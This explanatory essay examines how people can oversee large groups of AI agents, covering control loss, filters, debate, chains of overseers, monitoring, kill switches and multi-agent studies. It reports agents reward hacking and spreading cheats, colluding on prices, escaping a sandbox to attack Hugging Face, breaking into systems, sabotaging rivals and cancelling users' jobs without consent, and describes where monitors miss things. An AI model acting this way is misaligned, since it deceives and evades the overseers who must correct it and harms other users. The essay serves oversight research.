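Layers also distort what passes through them. The economist Oliver Williamson called this "control loss" in a 1967 paper and illustrated it with an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Starting with a drawing of an owl, eighteen people each copied the previous drawing, and the last one was recognisably a cat.

In a simple version of Williamson's model, every supervisor has s subordinates, and each layer passes on a share α of the intent it receives. With n layers below the person at the top, the s^n agents at the bottom receive α^n of the original intent. With ten subordinates per supervisor, a million agents at the bottom require six layers. If each layer passes on 90%, about 53% of the original intent reaches those agents.

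| Subordinates per supervisor | Layers for a million agents | Intent that arrives if each layer passes on 90% | Intent that arrives if each layer passes on 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 53% | 94% |
| 100 | 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 81% | 98% |

The percentages per layer are assumptions. The table makes wide spans look better than they should, because a supervisor with 1,000 subordinates has less attention for each than one with ten, and would probably pass on less.

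Williamson used the model to explain why firms don't grow forever, but a group of cheap agents may grow very large before it reaches the limit. A seventh layer would have ten million agents. Although only 48% of the original intent would reach them, the group would do nine times as much useful work as it did with six layers. An owner who counts only useful work would keep adding layers. The model treats work that departs from the intent as merely wasted, but such work can also do harm, as when an agent misunderstands its task and deletes a database.

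The same arithmetic applies when problems are reported upward. If each of six layers reports 90% of the serious problems it hears about, the person at the top learns of about 53% of them. An organisation can shorten the path by letting any agent alert a person directly, or by having people audit the bottom layer at random.

Filling the layers with people would take 111,111 supervisors for a million agents, or one for every nine, if each supervisor had ten subordinates. Control would then rest on human attention, as it does in firms, but the cost of employing so many supervisors would cancel much of the benefit of using agents. AI systems will therefore have to fill most of the layers.

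### Flatter groups and exact copies

AI groups may need fewer layers of managers than human ones, as the case for firms made of copies assumes. An operator can put exactly the same instruction in a million context windows, so it doesn't get distorted as it passes from one layer to the next.

This works well for orders that apply to everyone, such as "make no payments", but less well for divided work. Somebody has to write each agent an instruction for its own part, and every division of the task is another chance to misunderstand the goal. The paper on delegation borrows the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of requests that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. If that zone is wide, a slight misunderstanding can pass down a long chain of agents because none of them questions it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge a request that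 is permitted but ambiguous, or to ask a person about it.

Agents can also drift away from an instruction they received intact. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Training can therefore raise α, but copying instructions exactly does not bring it to 100%.

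If agents share a base model and every copy understands an instruction in the same way, no further meaning is lost as they pass it along. But if the first copy misreads the person's intent, a million agents may act on that misreading, and none is likely to notice because their errors are correlated.

A flat group also gives its orchestrator more reports than it can read. The delegation paper warns that a central orchestrator is a single point of failure.

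### A filter in front of one reviewer

Supervision by exception uses a filter instead of managers. The filter, which may be a simple program or another model, reads everything and passes only suspicious items to a person. Suppose 100 agents each produce four items an hour, and the filter flags 5% of the 400. Reviewing those 20 items at three minutes each takes one person the full hour. Without the filter, that person could cover only five agents.

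Suppose that 1% of the items are harmful and the filter catches 80% of those. Of the four harmful items an hour, 3.2 reach the reviewer and the filter misses 0.8, or 32 in a 40-hour week. A more careful reviewer wouldn't catch these, because the reviewer never sees them, and adding agents would increase the number missed.

| Agents | Reviewers needed | Harmful items an hour | Missed at an 80% catch rate | Catch rate needed to miss only 0.8 an hour |
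|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 8 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 400 | 80 | 99.8% |

Making the filter flag fewer items would reduce the number of reviewers needed, but only up to a point. A thousand agents produce 40 harmful items an hour and one person can read 20, so one reviewer could not keep up with more than 500 agents, even with a perfect filter. The limit is now the quality of the filter and the agents rather than the reviewer's attention.

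It is also hard to find out how much a filter misses. In the example with 100 agents, the 380 unflagged items contain 0.8 harmful ones on average, or about one in 475. Someone who read unflagged items at random would need about 24 hours to find one. Planting known errors takes much less time, but it tests only how well the filter catches the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant.

The reviewer's performance may suffer too. Five out of six flagged items in the example are false alarms, and people who get constant false alarms tend to approve things by habit. The delegation paper recommends letting low-risk work run without interruption and requiring a written justification from the reviewer when the system is uncertain. It also warns that people who see only the exceptions lose the routine practice they need to judge them, and suggests giving them some ordinary tasks as well. That is sensible,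 but the extra tasks use some of the attention the filter saved.

### Debate and chains of overseers

A filter for difficult work has to be an AI model, and it may be less capable than the agents it checks. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system.

One method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a judge's question, whereas the agents in the earlier voting experiments try to agree. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, which narrows the dispute until it is small enough for the judge to check. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards the debaters for winning.

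Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 300-page financial analysis is sound. One says that a table on page 212 counts a subsidiary's revenue twice. The other can defend the table or concede, but either way the judge has to read one page instead of 300. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose when both debaters are equally able. It fails if the debaters cooperate with each other, if some false answers are easier to argue for than true ones, or if the last disputed point is still too difficult for the judge.

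Recursive oversight instead uses a chain of models, each checking a slightly stronger one. People check the first model, which is weak enough for them to understand, and once they trust it, it checks the next. The chain resembles an inverted hierarchy, since each overseer is less capable than the model it checks. Every check has to be right, because a model that wrongly passes becomes the next overseer.

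In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and used its rating on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena to measure its general ability. They then estimated the chain's chance of success against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer. In an ordinary contest with that gap, the weaker side wins about one time in eleven.

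| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden enemy among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a flaw that another model hid in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
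| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | Monitors improve, opponents stay about the same | 9.4% |

The debate result looks best, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. In all four games, success generally falls as the gap widens. The code game has the most worrying trend, although stronger models were only more likely to produce a flaw that worked, and were no better at hiding a working one from the inspector.

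Whether a chain of overseers helps depends on how much easier overseeing is than getting past the overseer. Suppose an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each side's game rating rises by one point per point of general ability. Against a system 1,000 points stronger, the overseer is effectively 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. If the gap is split evenly across six links, each overseer faces a system only 167 points stronger, so it is 633 points ahead and succeeds 97.5% of the time. All six succeed 86% of the time. Without the initial advantage, splitting the gap lowers the chance of success. At a gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 both succeed only 6% of the time.

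Adding overseers therefore does not make up for a task in which errors are hard to expose. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

The percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The study did not run whole chains, so the percentages come from curves fitted to single games. The models are from 2025 or earlier and misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. In a real chain, the links may also fail together, for example when the overseer and the overseen model share a blind spot.

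Even a reliable chain of oversight can fail if people rely on it repeatedly. If they use it once a month and it has a 1% chance of failing each time, the chance that they have lost control reaches about 50% after 69 months, or less than six years.

### Monitoring inside AI companies

AI companies already use AI overseers to watch their own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions, and the most serious cases go to people. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so the computing power needed for monitoring grows with the amount of work.

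OpenAI's system seems fast enough for some real problems. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it raised an alert within 15 minutes when a model reached the live internet during training in September, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The replay is encouraging, but the September case is better evidence because it was new, whereas OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong in the Hugging Face incident when it built the system.

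A filter also misses anything outside the transcripts it searches. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company found this set in August while gathering material for METR, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending three minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 230 working years. The scan found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about the search's coverage, but less reassuring about errors that Claude might overlook in its own work.

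METR has since given a more critical assessment. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that people did not intend. It considers its safeguards likely to prevent such harm from problems it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from unknown problems that affect a model's behaviour generally. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it had looked from outside.

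The review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. If they are right, better models will weaken the main reason for the low risk, and monitoring will have to improve at least as quickly.

### Rules for markets and chains of agents

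Since any single overseer can fail, some researchers want to combine several kinds of safeguard. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards for markets in which many agents trade services.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or expensive | Separation from the open internet, a legal owner on record for every agent, automatic halts |
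| Safety of each agent | Set minimum standards for entry | Resistance to attacks, a reliable way to shut the agent down |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect new problems | Trained human overseers with authority to intervene, continuous testing |
| Regulation | Enforce responsibility from outside | Liability law, insurance, international standards |

Several of the ideas come from financial markets. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading between agents when activity rises abnormally fast, first by limiting a few agents and eventually by pausing all trading. An agent would have to deposit money before taking on a risky job and would lose the deposit if an independent overseer found the agent negligent. A tax could discourage agents from flooding a shared database with repetitive text, which makes the database worse for everyone else.

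These measures require less human attention because they apply automatically, and a legal owner can be held responsible however many agents there are. But the proposal also relies on people to approve actions that affect the outside world, which the paper acknowledges may become infeasible when there are many to review. Safe agents may also lose business to cheaper ones that skip the checks, so the paper proposes safety certificates that would let them charge more.

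Four layers also help much less if a monitor, an AI judge and a certifier share a base model, because they will tend to miss the same problems.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* adds rules for chains in which one agent hands work to another. The most important rule is to delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result. If nobody can, the delegating agent must divide the task until every part can be checked. For the financial report, this works for the revenue table and the currency conversions but works badly for the paragraph on the company's prospects, because dividing a judgement into checkable statements can leave out the judgement itself.

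Other rules limit the damage. An agent that delegates part of its job may pass on only the permissions that part requires, so an agent assigned to read filings can't send email. When a step fails, the system may give it to another agent if the step is reversible, but otherwise it must stop or call a person.

When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, Tomašev and colleagues expect B to check C's work and sign a report on it. A checks how well B does its checking and is not expected to watch C. This keeps A's workload small, but it also lets loss of control build up, because every signature depends on the one below.

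They propose interrupting the chain with "liability firebreaks", fixed points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. An agent cannot pay damages, so the first option is meaningful only if a human or corporate owner stands behind it. The second restores the original intent but takes up the person's attention. In the hierarchy of a million agents, a firebreak at the third layer would involve 1,000 supervising agents. If each asked one question that took three minutes to answer, the person would need 50 hours.

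Both papers propose designs, and neither tests its rules on working agents. The rules on permissions and irreversible actions are the easiest to apply and also the most convincing, because they still work when nobody is paying attention.

### Stopping agents and knowing when to

Stopping agents has become much easier than supervising them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Each job has an identification number, and whenever it needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After a stop order, Control Room denies permission and the model produces nothing more for that job. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused. The delay occurs because OpenAI stores permissions temporarily to handle the number of requests, and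 the company is trying to reduce it to zero.

The design does not rely on the job to stop itself, because the check happens where the model runs. But it covers only OpenAI's research systems, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that other parts of the job's software may keep running after the model has stopped. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how often the system has stopped a job by mistake.

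The 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitoring system has decided to stop the job. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors noticing something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the agents would keep working for an hour before the halt began. At the rate of the Navier–Stokes run, they would send about 30,000 messages in that hour and another 300 during the halt.

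The rule for doubtful cases may matter more than the speed of the switch. A reviewer who must prove that something is wrong before stopping the agents will often be too late, because understanding the problem takes the most time. OpenAI's rule reverses the burden of proof, so its staff can act safely on an alarm they do not yet understand. However, false alarms interrupt useful work, and managers under pressure to finish may resent the rule.

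It also does nothing about problems that never raise an alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says monitoring depends on how clearly a model's reasoning and actions reveal mistakes or unsafe behaviour. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. OpenAI therefore tests how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. If a new model did worse on that test, the switch would still work in 35 seconds, but people would less often know they needed to use it.

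## Is a group safe when each member is?

Most safety tests cover one agent at a time. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found hardly any tests of groups in the safety reports that developers publish with new models. If agents change each other's behaviour, the rate at which a single agent breaks a rule is a poor guide to the group. Testing one agent would be enough if each agent behaved the same way whatever the others did. A supervisor who found that one agent broke a rule in one run out of a thousand could then expect about a thousand violations from a million copies run once each.

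*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a group of safe agents is not safe by default. Agents that each pass an audit may drift into collusion as they deal with one another, and auditing any one of them will not detect it. The paper is theoretical, but Anthropic has seen this happen in a simulated market. It gave three to eight agents the same wholesale price and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Honest shops also match competitors' prices, so the collusion is visible only in the prices of the whole group.

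### How an accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest controlled test of how agents influence each other. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, four-fifths of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, much as a test of an adding program might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents that cheated ignored these instructions and wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

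In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
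| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The jump to 94% is far too large to be explained by differences between the experiments. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. Once an automatic check accepts that cheat, most of the other agents are likely to cheat too.

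Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the code may show agents a method that works. Both seem to matter, because changing only the label changed how many agents cheated, and most still copied a cheat when it was labelled "rejected". Some of the effect occurs without a group. When told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not told this.

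Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because the other cheaters arose on their own. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

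The result also depends on the model. In all 84 runs where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A developer could have found this difference between the models by testing one agent at a time, if the test included a planted record of a teammate's cheat. Single-agent tests are therefore still useful if they reproduce what an agent would see in a group, but it is hard to know in advance what that will be.

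### When checking is somebody else's job

Agents can also make a group less safe by keeping strictly to their own part of the work. In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others present could act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in teams of nine Claude agents, made up of one project manager and eight programmers.

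In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of

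(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the sepsis cases, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from its model's ability or from the team's results on another task.

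Programmers responsible for one module often never ran the whole program on patient data, so they did not find out how many cases it missed. When agents in teams did find out, they were more likely to ignore the problem, excuse it or leave it to someone else. The table shows how much of the difference in the sepsis task these behaviors explain, averaged over the five models. The last column compares runs in which agents were equally likely to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it.

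| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | The same, with equal testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was a programmer assigned to check the whole program and allowed to change any file. Adding this role restored the testing and fixing that a single agent does. The safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing the work, had little effect on testing but seems to have made agents more cautious within their own modules. Using both was the most reliable remedy.

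Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety and requiring programmers to pass concerns to the project manager did not work either. Group chat helped some models a little.

The evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap is good for sepsis but weak for the news task, where diffusion consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The classifications of the agents' behaviour could also be biased, because the Claude model that made them already knew how each run had ended.

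An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap in consulting work. When some agents objected to unethical proposals, the others stopped emailing them, which made the team's final proposal less likely to refuse the client's request. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the consulting and sepsis tasks, but not on the news task. The GPT models mostly showed no gap. Better training of individual agents can thus make teams safer, but the large sepsis gaps for the later Opus 4.6 and 4.7 suggest that it doesn't do so reliably.

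### When each agent has its own user

The agents in these teams all had the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent a different user and compared the results with those of one agent acting for everybody. In its 77 scenarios, users shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a group food order.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in larger groups did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

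GPT and Qwen agents did too much, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a supervisor who looked only at total output would have preferred the groups that interfered with some users' jobs.

Messages often did not reach an agent's context window in time. In the food and travel bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the relevant request in at least 94% of runs, but had it in its context window when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73% of the cases succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate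 from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent succeeded 84.3% of the time, but it did not get the clearer instructions.

Most of these are failures of coordination, not misconduct. The single agent also had the advantage of seeing every request in one place. Conflicting goals can lead to worse behaviour. Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. They soon began sabotaging each other's work and locking each other out. Mythos 5 agents eventually agreed on a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or not at all. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

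### Groups that correct themselves

Some agents resist when others misbehave. In a September 2026 case study of a group of agents doing research, Paglieri and colleagues found that some agents cheated and others reported the cheating to the group. According to Vaid, the agents that reported the cheating had no way to stop it from spreading. So the group could detect its own misconduct, which is useful to a supervisor who is paying attention, but could not correct it without help.

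Vaid's experiments suggest that a warning works better if it comes before the record labels a cheat "accepted". After an honest agent warned the team about a faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record had already labelled it "accepted". More warnings also help. With one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings.

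Letting agents punish each other is riskier. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report rule-breakers in three simulated settings, where any report removed the accused agent. Half the agents were models the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, or told to win at all costs. The badly trained ones filed false reports against competitors, and in two of the settings honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. A better system kept a reliability score for each agent and penalised repeated false reports more heavily. At its best, it removed half as many honest agents while catching the same share of bad ones.

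Harmful ideas do not spread easily in every group, either. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instructed one agent in a team of six to convert the others to a cause. Protecting whales spread more easily than AI supremacy, which no Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents adopted. A brief warning in the agents' instructions gave almost complete protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Vaid's cheats may have spread so much better because an agent that preaches AI supremacy is easier to recognise as a problem than a teammate whose code has just passed.

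### From the laboratory to working groups

Laboratory studies make misbehaviour more likely than it is in ordinary work. Vaid put a faulty test in every problem and planted the first cheat in most experiments, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no program could meet. But groups of agents doing ordinary work also get impossible tasks, and they have misbehaved without a planted example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated without authorisation to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

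OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes behaviour much like that in the experiments. Agents adopted one another's goals. One hesitated over a step it considered unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. As in Vaid's experiments, agents with no honest way to succeed looked for a dishonest one. Some agents refused to take part, argued against particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. Tomer Simon's *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact joined the attack, though some of the others may have been busy with other things.

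It is less certain that the group caused the misconduct. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the others unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have encouraged behaviour that had already begun. Tomer Simon adds that the investigators, who relied partly on automated tools, warn that they may have overstated the coordination. The agents also ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and software of its ordinary product, the model's tendency to break into computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The incident is so far good evidence about groups of agents used in research inside AI companies, and weaker evidence about a customer's team of agents.

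Group size also makes it harder to predict what working groups will do. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that groups playing a simple coordination game can develop biases that their members lack. The effect did not grow steadily with size, but the groups' behaviour became predictable above a critical size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how opinions shift in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the larger groups were at least as susceptible as a group of 50. A test with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a thousand will behave, but a test with a few hundred might be a reasonable one. Neither study involved agents doing practical work.

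### What a supervisor should watch

Shared records should be checked first, because one bad entry can reach every agent. A person who can read only twenty entries a day should read the ones that most agents will open. Vaid recommends labelling work "accepted" only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Deleting a rejected cheat from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this. Restarting agents seems to remove much of the influence of an accepted cheat. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

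Warnings and objections are the most useful things to look for in the agents' messages. They should go straight to a person, since other agents may ignore them and a warning helps much less once the system has accepted the cheat. Software can also flag an agent that suddenly stops receiving messages, as happened to the objectors in the consulting teams, or one that acts before reading what others have sent it.

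Some problems appear only in patterns across agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking some unusual step on a given day. If they act independently, the supervisor should expect an average of one case a day, and five or more on only about one day in 270. Five cases in a day would therefore be a good reason to investigate, even if each looks harmless in its own transcript. The agents might be copying each other or responding to the same change in their surroundings. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents that were each trying to run their own jobs sent 2.4 million requests to a shared system, which accepted 117 of them.

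An AI overseer that reads one transcript at a time will miss such patterns, so at least one monitor needs to see the whole group. Anderson recommends using a different model for the monitors than for the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family, because copies of one model may go wrong together. Before putting a group to work, its owner can also plant an accepted cheat in a trial run, count how many agents follow it, and check whether any warning reaches a person.
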